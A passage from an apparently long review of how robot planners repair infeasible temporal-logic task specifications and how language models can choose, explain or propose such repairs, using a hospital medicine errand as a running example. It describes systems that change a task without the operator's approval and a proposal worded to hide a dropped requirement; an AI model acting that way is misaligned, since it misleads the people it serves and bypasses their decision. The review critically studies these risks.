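Buyukkocak and Aksaray compared this with maximising *time robustness*, an older measure of how far a behaviour can shift in time before a formula becomes true or false. Maximising time robustness led to relaxations of 0.465 and 0.461, depending on the direction of the shift. The older measure depends only on the worst violation, so reducing the others does not improve the score. It also gives a score of zero both to a robot that arrives in the last permitted second and to one that arrives a second later.

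Their new measure was bound to score best here, because it was the one their program minimised. The computing times are more informative. The solver needed 39 s with the new measure, compared with 1,119 s and 633 s with the older one.

Removing a subtask can be the better outcome. In a smaller test, a robot had to stay on one side from 15 to 25 s, reach the other side by 45 s, and be back by 85 s. Maximising time robustness produced a plan that was late for all three subtasks. The new program dropped the first subtask and completed the other two on time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how important the first subtask is, which the average does not reflect because it weights all three equally.

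The method does not yet cover errands like the hospital delivery. It excludes "until", which can be relaxed in several ways, and formulas of the form "at the pharmacy, and from there eventually in the ward". An engineer would have to specify the order of the stops another way. Buyukkocak and Aksaray returned to the subject in 2025 with a method for online planning, in which the robot replans while moving.

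Kamale and Vasile write their team missions in *time-window temporal logic*, which was designed around such intervals. A typical task is to stay at a place for two minutes within the first five minutes. Buyukkocak and Aksaray note that earlier work on this logic used automata to lengthen or shorten the windows when necessary.

### Relaxing a schedule one conflict at a time

If the travel times are known, a planner can find the necessary delays without a model of the robot's movement. Peng Yu and Brian Williams developed such a method, called conflict-directed relaxation, for over-constrained schedules. It treats the task as a set of events with minimum and maximum times between them.

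In the extended hospital errand, the robot has to make its handover by 60 s (D) and be back at its dock by 90 s (C). The trip to the pharmacy takes 20 s, the dry route to the ward 60 s, and the way back 45 s. A schedule is impossible exactly when some chain of minimum times is longer than the maximum time allowed for it. For D, the chain is 20 + 60 = 80 s, which is 20 s too long. The conflict therefore shows both which requirements clash and that the limits involved have to grow by 20 s in total.

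The algorithm keeps a list of candidate repairs, sorted by price. It tests the cheapest one. If the schedule works, the search is over. If not, the algorithm extracts a conflict and adds the cheapest ways of resolving it to the list. Suppose each second of delay has a price of 1 and taking the corridor, which cuts the way to the ward to 30 s, has a price of 40:

| Candidate tested | Price | Conflict found | Candidates added |
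|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route, no changes | 0 | D is 20 s short | Dry route with D + 20 s (price 20); corridor (price 40) |
| Dry route, D + 20 s | 20 | C is 35 s short | Dry route with D + 20 s and C + 35 s (price 55) |
| Corridor, no delays | 40 | C is 5 s short | Corridor with C + 5 s (price 45) |
| Corridor, C + 5 s | 45 | None | |

The first candidate that works is the repair with the lowest penalty, because every candidate left on the list has a higher penalty and resolving further conflicts can only increase it. Each conflict gives the exact shortfall, so the algorithm does not have to try delays of 1 s, 2 s and so on. If W were hard, the corridor would not be on the list, and the search would end with the dry route at a penalty of 55.

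### Linear and quadratic prices

Return to the original errand, which is 20 s late by the dry route. Each extra second of deadline and each extra metre of region removes one second of this delay. If the deadline moves by *t* seconds and the region grows by *s* metres, the errand becomes feasible when *t* + *s* ≥ 20. The shape of the penalty decides how the change is divided:

| Penalty | New deadline | Place of handover |
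|---|---|---|
| *t* + 2*s* | 80 s | In the ward |
| *t*² + 2*s*² | 73.3 s | 6.7 m short of the ward |

With the linear penalty, a metre always adds twice as much as a second. Replacing a metre with a second lowers the penalty by 1 every time, so the whole change falls on the deadline. With squares, each further step adds more than the one before. If the deadline were extended by all 20 seconds, the last second would add 20² − 19² = 39 to the penalty, while the first metre would add only 2. Shifting some of the change to the region lowers the penalty until a little more time adds as much as a little more distance, which happens when 2*t* = 4*s*, so *t* is twice *s*. In a program with one-second steps, the nearest whole numbers are 13 s and 7 m.

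With any number of requirements, linear penalties likewise tend to put the change on the few that remove the most delay for the least penalty, while squared penalties change every requirement that can help. Ghosh and colleagues mostly minimise the plain sum of the slacks because it tends to leave more of them at zero.

With linear penalties, a tiny change in a weight can reverse the answer. If each metre short has a weight of 1.01, the robot delivers to the ward at 80 s. At 0.99, it stops 20 m short at 60 s. If the same two weights are applied to *s*² instead, the robot is about 10 s late and 10 m short in both cases. Squared penalties are therefore less sensitive to small errors when the user is unsure of the weights.

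Squaring also gives very small violations very little penalty. Suppose an unlocked door lets the robot finish exactly at its 60 s deadline, and the planner's objective includes a reward of 0.5 per second of delay for the battery charge saved by driving slower. With a linear penalty of 1 per second, the robot arrives on time. With a penalty of *t*², where *t* is the delay in seconds, the planner minimises *t*² − 0.5*t*, and the robot arrives 0.25 s late although it could have met the deadline. The procedure of Ghosh and colleagues avoids this by adding slack only after planning has failed and by ignoring all other objectives until it has found the repair.

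Linear penalties are easier to explain to a user. "The medicine will reach the ward 20 seconds late" describes a single change, made because a second of delay has a smaller penalty than a metre of distance. Under the quadratic penalty, the medicine is 13 seconds late and a nurse still has to walk 7 m to fetch it. Quadratic penalties make more sense for losses of the same kind, for example when five patients would rather each wait a few seconds than have one of them wait a minute. A user who only wants to prevent one very large change can keep the linear penalties and set a cap. If the cap is 15 s of extra time, the robot is 15 s late and stops 5 m short.

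### When the smallest relaxation is dangerous

Wu and Lyu tested minimising slack in a simulated emergency. A car is approaching an intersection with an ambulance close behind it when a pedestrian steps into the road. The car has to stay in its lane, keep 3 m from the pedestrian and keep 5 m from the ambulance. When the controller simply braked, the ambulance hit the car. A controller that minimised the total slack slowed the car gradually, and the car nearly hit the pedestrian.

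Their own method does not penalise slack below the cap. It estimates the risk to each of the other road users as the share of ten sampled futures in which the car comes too close to them. It then looks for plans in which nobody's risk can fall without somebody else's rising, and picks the one closest to the controls originally planned. In this scene, the car left its lane and passed the pedestrian at a safe distance. The method let the car break the lane rule because doing so harmed neither of the other road users. The sum of the slacks had counted a metre outside the lane the same as a metre closer to a person.

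This is a single staged scene, and a high enough weight on the pedestrian might have led the simpler method to the same manoeuvre. The new method also takes much longer, because it solves a separate program for each combination of risk limits. This took 2.7 s here and 44.8 s in a motorway scene where the method accounted for the risks to three of the four other road users. Wu and Lyu computed the controls in advance, because a real car would need new ones every 0.1 s.

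## What a language model adds to the repair

A solver can prove that the hospital robot cannot deliver the medicine within 60 s, and it can calculate that 20 more seconds or 20 fewer metres would be enough. It cannot determine which change the person would rather accept, because the formula usually doesn't contain that preference. Existing methods take the preference from weights, rankings or lists of permitted changes that somebody has to write in advance, but a language model might find it in the person's instruction.

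Suppose two people send the robot on the same errand, and both tell it to stay out of the wet corridor:

- "Take the medicine to the nurse in the ward, within a minute if you can. She can't leave her patient."
- "The ward needs the medicine within a minute. If you're running late, someone will come out to meet you."

A translator could easily turn both requests into the same formula, P ∧ R ∧ D ∧ W, which is infeasible. But the first person would accept a late delivery, and the second would accept a handover outside the ward. A solver given only the formula has to treat the two requests alike. According to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025), most methods for infeasible optimisation problems find minimal adjustments, often without accounting for the user's preferences.

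A repair involves five decisions:

1. Diagnose which requirements clash.
2. Choose what may change.
3. Choose by how much.
4. Verify that the robot has a plan for the changed specification.
5. Approve the change or refuse it.

Systems differ in how many of these steps they give the model. A bad choice at the second step produces a plan the user doesn't want, while a mistake at the fourth can make the robot carry out a plan that doesn't work.

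### A choice between time and place

In the drone system of Ping and colleagues, the language model makes only part of the second decision. When the planner finds no trajectory, the solver returns an irreducibly inconsistent system, and the program traces the inequalities in that system back to the STL formula, as Ghosh and colleagues do. The program records four things about each conflict: the numerical condition that fails, the time steps at which it applies, the operator that governs it, such as "eventually", and its role in the task.

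The language model receives these records together with the original instruction and the unrepaired formula. For each conflict, it chooses whether to relax the time or the condition. The optimiser, not the model, sets the amount of relaxation using slack variables, and the planner then solves the repaired formula. The program withholds conditions marked as safety-critical, such as obstacles and no-fly zones, so the model cannot relax them. The model could still relax a safety-critical condition that was not marked.

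In the hospital errand, with W marked as safety-critical, the model could move the deadline to 80 s or let the robot hand over 20 m short of the ward. It could not combine a smaller change to each, because Ping and colleagues rule out mixed repairs of a single conflict to keep the result easy to interpret. This conflict therefore needs no weights to compare seconds with metres. The weights still matter if the model relaxes the time in one conflict and the distance in another.

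Limiting the model to two options also rules out some sensible answers, such as suggesting a locker beside the pharmacy or dropping a stop. The program gives no slack to conditions "deemed non-negotiable", but neither option lets the model deem a condition non-negotiable, and the paper doesn't explain who decides this.

The repair also does not always use the least slack possible. Unlike Ghosh and colleagues, Ping and colleagues keep the planner's other objectives during the repair, so their optimiser still favours a wide margin and gentle control. It may extend a deadline further than necessary if this allows gentler control of the drone.

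The paper's one example of a repair takes place in a simulated area of 100 m by 100 m. A drone must reach a goal region within 20 s and always avoid an obstacle. The obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal, and the drone's top speed of 5 m/s is too slow to make the detour in time. The system extends the deadline to 30 s, and the drone flies around the obstacle to the original goal. The paper doesn't report whether a deadline shorter than 30 s would also have worked.

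This example shows that the steps fit together, but it hardly tests the language model. The system treated the size and position of the goal region as safety-critical too, so the deadline was the only thing left to relax. A program that always relaxed the deadline would have produced the same repair. A better test would use pairs of instructions like the two above, which share a formula but need different repairs.

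Ping and colleagues report no success rate over a larger set of repairs, and they don't name the model that makes the choice. They also flew a real drone, which searched three rescue areas within 60 s while avoiding five no-fly zones, but that task was feasible and needed no repair. The system never asks the operator to approve a change, so an operator who asked for 20 s because a victim had little air left would get a 30 s flight without agreeing to it.

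### Designs that give the model more decisions

Other researchers let the model write the change itself. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model to suggest changes to impossible travel requests. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, 2023) uses it to find or select edits to unsolvable planning problems. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate new skills for the robot. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) has it translate written requirements into LTL and revise the formulas if they contradict each other.

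| System | Diagnoses | Chooses what changes | Chooses how much | Verifies | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | Solver | Model, outside the safety conditions | Optimiser | Planner | Nobody |
| Hao and colleagues | Solver | Model, with feedback from the user | Model or user | Solver | User |
| Caglar and colleagues, search first | No separate step | Model, from a list of edits that work | Search | Search | Nobody |
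| Meng and colleagues | Synthesis program | Designer: only skills and broken assumptions | Model | Synthesis program | Nobody |
| Andresel and colleagues | Satisfiability checker | Model or engineer | Model or engineer | Satisfiability checker | Engineer |

All five systems use a conventional program for verification. The tests by Hao and colleagues show why, by comparing the full system with versions that lack one of its parts. The tests used GPT-4, so they are outdated as a measure of what models can do.

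In that system, the model turns a travel request into code for a satisfiability solver. If no trip meets the request, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, and the model can look up flights or other facts before suggesting a change. In one case, there is no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, so the model searches for destinations that do have a flight and proposes one. The user can agree, refuse, state a preference or propose a different change. The model then edits the code, and the solver runs again.

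The test set contained 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and 12 for trips within the United States. Simulated users replied to the suggestions; one agreed to everything, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the airline. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a feasible trip, averaged over the users.

| Version | 39 Christmas trips | 12 US trips |
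|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| User answers only "agree" or "disagree" | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Model doesn't see the unsatisfiable core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

Without the solver, three quarters of the attempts failed. That version also had only one round, because there was no way to detect that the first suggestion had failed, so the figure reflects the loss of both the check and further attempts. Including the core helped on average, but for users with a fixed budget, the version without it solved one more request in each set than the full system.

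These rates measure how often the repair produced a feasible trip, not whether anyone would want to take it. For example, a simulated user who insists on a particular airline accepts a different city, but a real traveller who wanted to visit her sister would not.

### Ranking the possible repairs

A search through possible edits to an unsolvable planning problem often finds many that make it solvable, but gives no basis for choosing among them. Caglar and colleagues call an edit *sound* if it makes the problem solvable. They also want it to be *likely*, meaning that the edited problem is probably the one somebody intended, or that the change could plausibly happen in the world. They expect language models to judge this well for everyday activities, which people describe at length on the internet, and less well for the inner workings of a Mars rover.

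They compare three ways of combining the model with a search. The model can propose the whole edit alone, with no guarantee that the edit is sound. It can choose from a list of sound edits that the search has already found. Or it can rank possible edits first, so that the search favors the highest-ranked ones. They rule out a fourth method, in which the model guides the search throughout, because it would take too much computation.

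In the ranking version, each edit has a higher cost than all the edits ranked above it put together. The same scheme would work for the extended hospital errand, in which the robot also has to be back at its dock by 90 s (C). Suppose the model ranks the requirements from the easiest to give up to the hardest as D, C, W, R, P. Costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 meet the condition, and the four minimal correction sets then compare like this:

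| Requirements removed | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| {D, C} | 1 + 2 = 3 | Medicine reaches the ward late by the dry route |
| {W, C} | 4 + 2 = 6 | Medicine reaches the ward through the wet corridor |
| {R} | 8 | Handover at the pharmacy |
| {P} | 16 | Robot reaches the ward with an empty tray |

Counting requirements would have favoured giving up {P} or {R}. The model can rank these two as the hardest to give up using only the fact that a medicine delivery is pointless if there is no medicine or the medicine never leaves the pharmacy. An engineer doesn't have to write this fact down as a weight.

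The scheme shares the drawback of any strict priority order. It can also miss solutions. In the tests, the model ranked at most 20 edits, and the version that searches first stopped after 5,000 search steps or two hours, so the best edit may not have been on the list. Caglar and colleagues called their results promising, but the results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

This user may also reject a likely edit. Most people may prefer to avoid a wet corridor even if the delivery is late, but the person giving the instruction may have a patient who cannot wait.

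### Changing the robot's skills instead of the goal

Meng and colleagues keep the goal and extend what the robot can do. The guarantee on their controllers holds only as long as the environment behaves as the specification assumes. In one example, a factory robot is carrying a full cup to an area where empty cups are forbidden. The specification assumes that the cup cannot become empty on the way, but it empties. The language model proposes a new skill that lets the robot turn around, put the cup back on the loading table, and wait until it is full again.

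The model first describes the robot's workspace and its existing controller in plain English, because Meng and colleagues expect it to reason better about prose than about a long list of states. It then proposes skills, and a synthesis program checks whether a controller that uses them can guarantee the task. If not, the program sends the model a short message based on its analysis, for example that a new skill would drive the robot into a region blocked by a cone. This repeats for up to five rounds.

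The test used o1-preview, a 2024 model, and covered 12 broken assumptions with three runs each. The system succeeded in 35 of the 36 runs. Without the messages from the synthesis program it succeeded in 26, and without the plain-English descriptions in 20. In the smallest workspace, a purely formal search for new skills took 144 s on average, compared with 92 s for the full system. The formal search did not finish within 50 minutes in any of the three larger workspaces. Meng and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the language model ran on faster hardware with well-optimised software, and that they had few test cases.

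The program also relaxes the assumption that turned out to be false. This makes the specification as a whole stricter, because the robot now has to succeed in more situations.

Leaving the goal alone avoids the question of what the user would give up, but the robot may not be able to perform the new skill. The synthesis program checks only that the task would work if the robot had that skill. In the hospital errand, a model might propose a 40 m route from the pharmacy to the ward through a staff passage. The errand would then take exactly 60 s, and the check would succeed even if the passage didn't exist, unless the specification records which places are connected.

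### Success rates with newer models

The largest of these tests on more recent models comes from supply-chain planning. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) took optimisation models of supply chains that had a solution and inserted typical mistakes, such as a wrong delivery time, a reversed sign or a capacity far below demand. They gave 22 commercial and open language models the faulty optimisation model, a description of what it was meant to do, and the solver's report of which constraints clashed. Each language model could query the solver, change or remove constraints, and try again for up to 20 steps.

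On average, the 22 models made only 27.6% of the infeasible programs feasible. About one in four of these repairs failed a second test, which checked the solution against five principles of inventory theory. For example, raising a capacity limit can make a program feasible but let a factory receive orders for ten times what it can make. The two best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed both tests on 42.2% of the problems.

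Ao and colleagues also trained a pair of much smaller models for the task, with 8 billion parameters each, and the pair passed both tests on 81.7% of the problems. The training problems came from the same generator as the test problems, so these models may do less well on other kinds of mistake. Newer general models may also have narrowed the gap since February 2026.

The result supports the division of labour in the drone system. The language models here had to choose the constraint, the type of change and the number, and most of their failures were revisions that left the task infeasible. An optimiser with slack in the right constraints restores feasibility reliably, but it cannot account for a factory having no room for the orders unless someone writes that down as a constraint or a check.

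This test used supply-chain problems, not robot tasks, and every problem had an intended solution. It most closely resembles a robot task whose formula itself contains a mistake.

### When the translation is at fault

All the repairs in the earlier sections assume that the formula expresses what the person asked for. If a language model wrote the formula, a translation error may have made it infeasible, and the right remedy is then to translate the request again.

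Suppose the person told the hospital robot to "fetch the medicine and get it to the ward within a minute", and meant a minute from the pickup, because the medicine has to stay cool. The translator wrote a formula that started the minute at the dock instead. The errand is feasible under the correct formula, because the dry route from the pharmacy to the ward takes exactly 60 s.

Relaxing the wrong formula can do harm. If the model relaxes the formula for the place, the robot stops 20 m short of the ward unnecessarily. If it relaxes the one for the time, the deadline becomes 80 s and the robot happens to do the right thing today. But if the robot starts at the pharmacy tomorrow, the new deadline would let it keep the medicine out of the fridge for 80 s. If it starts 50 m from the pharmacy, it would need 110 s in total, so the planner would reject an errand that meets the person's real request.

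Ping and colleagues name misinterpretation as a possible cause of infeasibility, and argue that the smallest formal change can then be the wrong one. Yet both options they give the model keep the formula's structure and adjust a number in it. Their translator produced exactly the expected formula for 98.0% of 4,000 test instructions from the same dataset as its training examples, but mistranslations can make up much more than 2% of the tasks that need repair. Suppose the translator gets 20 of 1,000 instructions wrong, and 10 of those 20 formulas are infeasible. If 10 of the 980 correct formulas are infeasible too, half of the infeasible formulas are mistranslations.

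Translators also do worse on harder sentences. Andresel and colleagues tested models small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. Their best setup, which showed the model similar examples with their formulas, translated 75.0% of 36 difficult requirements as the experts intended. When they removed the examples that closely matched the test sentences, the share fell to 50.0%, or to 63.9% if defensible readings of ambiguous sentences are counted as correct.

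An unsatisfiable core can help expose a translation error. Andresel and colleagues use three requirements that conflict: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. When they reworded the second as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as "there is never a request". The checker still found a contradiction, but only between the second and third requirements. In English, these two are compatible, since somebody can make a request that nobody grants. If the original sentences behind a core don't conflict, that is a sign that the translation is wrong.

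Errors can also hide a conflict. For two other wordings of the second requirement, one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". This made the combined formula satisfiable even though the requirements conflict.

For robots, this check finds only some conflicts because it uses the formulas without a map. The hospital errand would pass, since a robot moving at 2 m/s could satisfy all four requirements. The conflict appears only when a planner adds the real distances and speed.

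Andresel and colleagues show the core to the engineer and send it back to the model, which tries to remove the conflict. They give no success rate for this step. If the requirements truly contradict each other, every faithful translation is inconsistent, so the model can remove the conflict only by changing the meaning of at least one requirement.

The same problem affects any system that treats infeasibility as a bug to fix. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write optimisation programs from a user's description. When the solver finds no solution, the tool asks the model to revise the program and tries again. Retrying is reasonable if the model made a mistake, but useless or worse if the user asked for something impossible. The paper proposes a classifier that would separate the two cases before any retry. The tool would then send only faulty programs back to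 the model. If the request was impossible, it would find the smallest set of conflicting constraints and explain the conflict to the user in ordinary language.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, lists three safeguards for the translation stage: checking the syntax, estimating how confident the system should be in the meaning, and representing spatial relations explicitly. Low confidence in the meaning would be a good reason to translate again before relaxing any part of the specification. The review adds that the system can still fail in several ways even with these safeguards.

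The misplaced clock in the hospital errand could be one of them. The formula is well formed, and "within a minute" often means a minute from now. The core also looks genuine, because on this map the robot cannot collect the medicine, keep out of the corridor and reach the ward within a minute of leaving its dock. The person who gave the instruction would notice the error at once if the robot reported the deadline as "60 seconds after I leave the dock".

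## Whether to propose a revision to the user

Checking a deadline with the user takes time, and the person waiting for the medicine may have none to spare. Once a planner has shown that a task is infeasible, the robot can refuse and explain, ask an open question, offer one or more revisions, or revise the task and proceed. For the hospital errand, with the pickup (P) and the ban on the wet corridor (W) as hard requirements, the user would get one of these messages:

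| Response | Message |
|---|---|
| Refuse and explain | "The medicine can't reach the ward within 60 seconds. The dry route takes 80 seconds, and the corridor is wet." |
| Ask an open question | "The medicine can't reach the ward within 60 seconds. What should change?" |
| Offer revisions | "Should the medicine reach the ward at 80 seconds, or will someone collect it 20 metres away at 60 seconds?" |
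| Revise and proceed | "The medicine is on its way and will be 20 seconds late." |

### When each response works best

Refusing makes most sense when the user has no right to change the requirement that blocks the task. Li, Siva and colleagues (2023) developed a system that lets a robot explain why it cannot complete a navigation task when the reason is somebody's privacy. The user cannot waive another person's privacy. Refusing is also useful if the robot names a problem the user can fix, such as a locked door. When the stakes are high, refusing is better only if doing nothing is safe, which may not be true when the robot is delivering medicine.

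An open question works best when the user knows of a solution that the specification doesn't mention. A nurse may know that a colleague is about to walk past the pharmacy, or may have the key to a door on a shorter route. The robot could not find either solution by searching its requirements.

Proposing revisions suits a user who can judge a change but not calculate it. Hardly anyone in the ward could work out that a change of 20 seconds is needed, but anyone there can decide whether it matters. The robot has to describe the change in terms the user understands, not as a list of literals to delete from an automaton.

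Revising and proceeding without asking the user is best when time is short, the change is small and a mistake is easy to correct. If the robot will be one second late, asking could delay it by more than that second. Whether a mistake can be corrected depends on which requirement changes. If the robot stops 20 m short of the ward and this turns out to be wrong, it can drive the remaining 20 m, but it cannot recover the time lost in a late delivery.

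### Asking on the way

How much a question delays the task depends on what the robot does while it waits for the answer. Suppose W is soft, so the corridor is an option, and the robot waits at its dock. Every second of waiting then delays every option by a second. The corridor route takes 50 s, so if the robot waits more than ten seconds, even this route misses the deadline.

However, every revision that keeps the pickup begins with the same 20 m drive to the pharmacy. If the robot sets off at once, the user has 20 s to choose between the corridor and the dry route without delaying either. If W is hard, the user has 60 s to choose between a late delivery and a handover 20 m short of the ward, because the two plans are the same until then. If the user cancels before the pickup, the robot wastes at most 40 m of driving, 20 m each way.

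The robot can carry out the steps that all the possible revisions share and ask the user about the rest. This is only acceptable if the shared steps do no harm when the user cancels.

### Explaining why a task is impossible

An explanation has to translate the clash back into words the user will recognise. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) described one of the first systems to do this for robot tasks. The system accepts commands in ordinary English, builds a controller if one exists, and otherwise explains in English what makes the task unachievable. The paper's examples involve a robot assistant in a hospital.

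Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, extend this work and show why the translation back is difficult. The command "Go to the hallway" becomes three formulas:

- The robot has not visited the hallway at the start.
- Once it has been there, it remembers the visit.
- It must always eventually have a memory of the visit.

The user never mentioned a memory, so a message about one would be confusing. The program therefore keeps a *generation tree*, which records how it turned each command into formulas. When formulas conflict, the program uses the tree to trace them back to the command that produced them, or to an assumption it added on its own. The user can then learn about an obstacle that isn't in the original text.

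Lignos and colleagues ran a user study that tested how well the system understood language by having inexperienced people give commands to a simulated search-and-rescue robot. They demonstrated the explanations separately, on a hospital example, so the study is not evidence that the explanations help people repair a task.

Raman and Kress-Gazit want to explain the user's specification, not rewrite it. A language model can easily do both in one message. In Choi and colleagues' system, the feasibility filter passes the failed subformulas to the model, which asks the operator to change the command. When one task required being in two distant areas at once, the model explained the problem and suggested visiting the areas separately or dropping one.

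These suggestions were sensible, but no program had checked them. The filter would test a suggestion only after the operator sent it back as a new command. In the hospital errand, a model that writes freely might suggest ten more seconds when the errand needs twenty. The user would agree to the revision and then receive a second refusal.

Choi and colleagues also asked three language models whether a mission was feasible. A virtual school bus had to visit three pick-up points between 8:30 and 9:00, while a school zone was closed from 8:00 to 9:00. An obstacle and the school zone completely cut off one pick-up point, so the mission was impossible. GPT-4o called it feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 were undecided. The filter rejected all three models' translations. The test used a single scenario, and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is weak evidence of what current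 models can do.

GPT-4o's explanation is still a useful example of a convincing mistake. Every route to the pick-up point crosses the restricted school zone, but the explanation was that the point was "reachable without crossing into the restricted school region" because the point itself lies outside the zone. An operator who checked only the point's position would have thought the explanation was correct.

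### Asking what the user meant

The user knows the purpose of the request, and the planner knows what the robot can do. "What should change?" is hard to answer because it requires both kinds of knowledge. It is better to start by asking what the request means, which requires only the user's knowledge. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) recommends resolving ambiguities before the robot starts, and treats the failure to build a controller as a sign that the instructions or the assumptions about the environment are inconsistent.

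Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, built a system that asks such questions before translating a requirement into STL. It first looks for missing information, such as a time, a number or a condition. Then it looks for wording with more than one meaning:

1. A trained classifier decides whether the requirement is ambiguous.
2. If so, a language model writes several candidate formulas for it.
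3. The program translates these back into English.
4. The model compares the English versions with the original and asks about the part on which they differ.

In the hospital errand with the misplaced clock, the candidates could differ on when the minute starts. If the user says it starts at the pickup, the errand needs no revision.

When the candidates were translated back into English, evaluators judged that 94.6% of GPT-4o's questions identified the real ambiguity, compared with 67.1% when the model compared the formulas directly. Given 50 unambiguous requirements, the GPT-4o version asked no questions, but two of its outputs were invalid or uncertain.

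Fang and colleagues tested the whole process with ten graduate students and researchers who had at least three years of experience in STL. Three of them answered the questions about each defective requirement. The system clarified 93.8% of these requirements and needed 3.7 rounds on average. That many rounds is reasonable for an engineer at a desk, but on the hospital errand, 3.7 rounds of ten seconds each would take 37 s, more than half the time available. A nurse with no knowledge of STL might also need more rounds than these experts.

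The formula can still be wrong after the user answers the system's questions correctly. In the paper's main example, a signal has to decrease for 30 seconds after another signal exceeds 0.2. The system asks by how much and from when, and the user answers that the signal should decrease by 0.5, starting when the other signal first exceeds the limit. But the final formula requires the signal to be below 0.5 rather than to decrease by 0.5, and it starts the 30 seconds at time zero. The robot should therefore state both the clarified request and the final formula in plain words.

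Fang and colleagues designed these questions for unclear requirements, not infeasible ones. If the user did mean a minute from the dock, clarification only confirms that the errand cannot be done, and somebody still has to choose which requirement to relax.

### Letting users loosen the rules themselves

A system can leave this choice to the user by providing a control for each requirement. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) does this in a planning assistant based on GPT-4. A language model extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL) and back into English. The user ticks the correct rules and sets the strictness of each with a slider. The language model then writes a plan, and a *model checker*, a program that tests a plan against formal rules, reports any rules the plan breaks. After three failed attempts, the system asks the user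 to adjust the rules or the sliders.

In the paper's hospital example, a counsellor has to escort three relatives, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. P3 must never be alone with P2 or with P4. The first few plans fail, so the user lowers the strictness of one rule to 50%, hoping the counsellor can take P2 and P4 together.

But the task is feasible under all the original rules. The counsellor can take P3 across, return for P2, bring P3 back, take P4 across, and return for P3. The model checker tests only the plan it receives, so the failed attempts showed only that GPT-4 had not found this solution. A robot that offers revisions after a few failed plans, without proof that the task is infeasible, would lead users to give up requirements unnecessarily.

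Twelve people, recruited through university mailing lists, tested VeriPlan. Each worked on two of three scenarios (the hospital escort, a dinner party and a weekly schedule). They used the full system and three versions with parts removed, and rated each version on seven-point scales. They rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Removing only the sliders significantly lowered just one rating, usefulness, and that result was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). The ratings measure participants' impressions, so they don't show whether the plans were better.

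The interviews suggest that a percentage is a poor way to express a compromise. Four participants couldn't tell what effect a given setting would have. Six raised the strictness of rules that the model kept breaking, so a high setting could mean that the model often broke the rule, not that the rule was important to the user. One participant set the rule that patients must not travel alone to 70%, and described this as trying to negotiate. VeriPlan can then accept a plan that breaks this rule, as long as it notifies the user, and is less likely to include the rule in the sample it checks. The patient is either escorted or not, so the user cannot know what the other 30% will allow, whereas a compromise such as "twenty seconds late" is much easier to judge.

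Ten of the twelve participants wanted the system to suggest specific changes. Several imagined choosing between different fixes, and one asked for a warning about rules that are too important to change, such as those that keep someone safe. This directly supports offering revisions, but the group was small, and these preferences don't show how well people would use the suggestions.

### The case against proposing

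A proposal can influence the decision it is supposed to leave to the user. Psychologists call one form of this *anchoring*, in which people judge later options against the first one they see. If the robot begins with "20 seconds late", the user may think only about whether that delay is acceptable and forget about the colleague who is walking past the pharmacy.

Frequent proposals can also turn approval into a habit. A nurse might get 30 requests in a shift, the first 29 for a delay of a few seconds and the last to drop the pickup. If the last request has the same layout and button as the others, the nurse may well approve it before reading to the end.

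The wording of a proposed revision can hide what would be lost, even from a user who reads every word. Suppose P is soft and the robot proposes, "The robot can be in the ward in 45 seconds, on time and without touching the wet floor." This is true and sounds better than any of the other revisions, but the robot would arrive with an empty tray. The message lists every requirement that the new plan keeps and omits the one it drops.

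The tests of these systems did not measure how often people would make these mistakes with a robot. Choi and colleagues report no trials with operators. Hao and colleagues used simulated users, whom a fluent explanation would not have swayed. VeriPlan made no suggestions, so its participants had none to approve too quickly. But one participant said that, if they had paid less attention, they might have accepted a wrong plan from the language model alone, because "I assume that it's an intelligent machine or something like that".

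That remark concerns a plan on a screen, in an invented scenario. A nurse dealing with a waiting robot would have less time to think but would know the ward and the patient, so the risk could be greater or smaller. A better test would mix bad revisions, such as the empty tray, into a series of reasonable ones and count how often users approve the bad ones.

The other responses have drawbacks too. Suppose the robot asks only what should change, to avoid influencing the user. The user offers ten more seconds, and the planner fails again. The user then lets the robot stop five metres short, and the planner still fails, because the two changes together make up less than the 20 seconds needed. The planner could have calculated that figure before the robot asked its first question. Refusing the task also leaves the user to guess, and revising it without asking gives the user no choice.

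This is a good reason to propose revisions, but also to let the user give answers that are not on the list. In Hao and colleagues' study, too, simulated travellers got a feasible trip more often when they could do more than agree or disagree.

### A proposal for the hospital errand

A good proposal describes each revision by its effect on the patient, which can differ from its effect on the formula. If the robot stops 20 m short of the ward at 60 s, it meets the revised specification on time, but a nurse then has to carry the medicine back to the ward. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, this takes about 14 s, so the medicine arrives at about 74 s, only 6 s earlier than if the robot had taken it all the way.

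A handover at the pharmacy looks like a much larger revision, because it moves the handover 60 m from the ward. Yet if somebody is already at the pharmacy and walks the dry route at the same pace, the medicine reaches the ward at about 63 s, earlier than with either of the other revisions. With P and W as hard requirements, the message could look like this:

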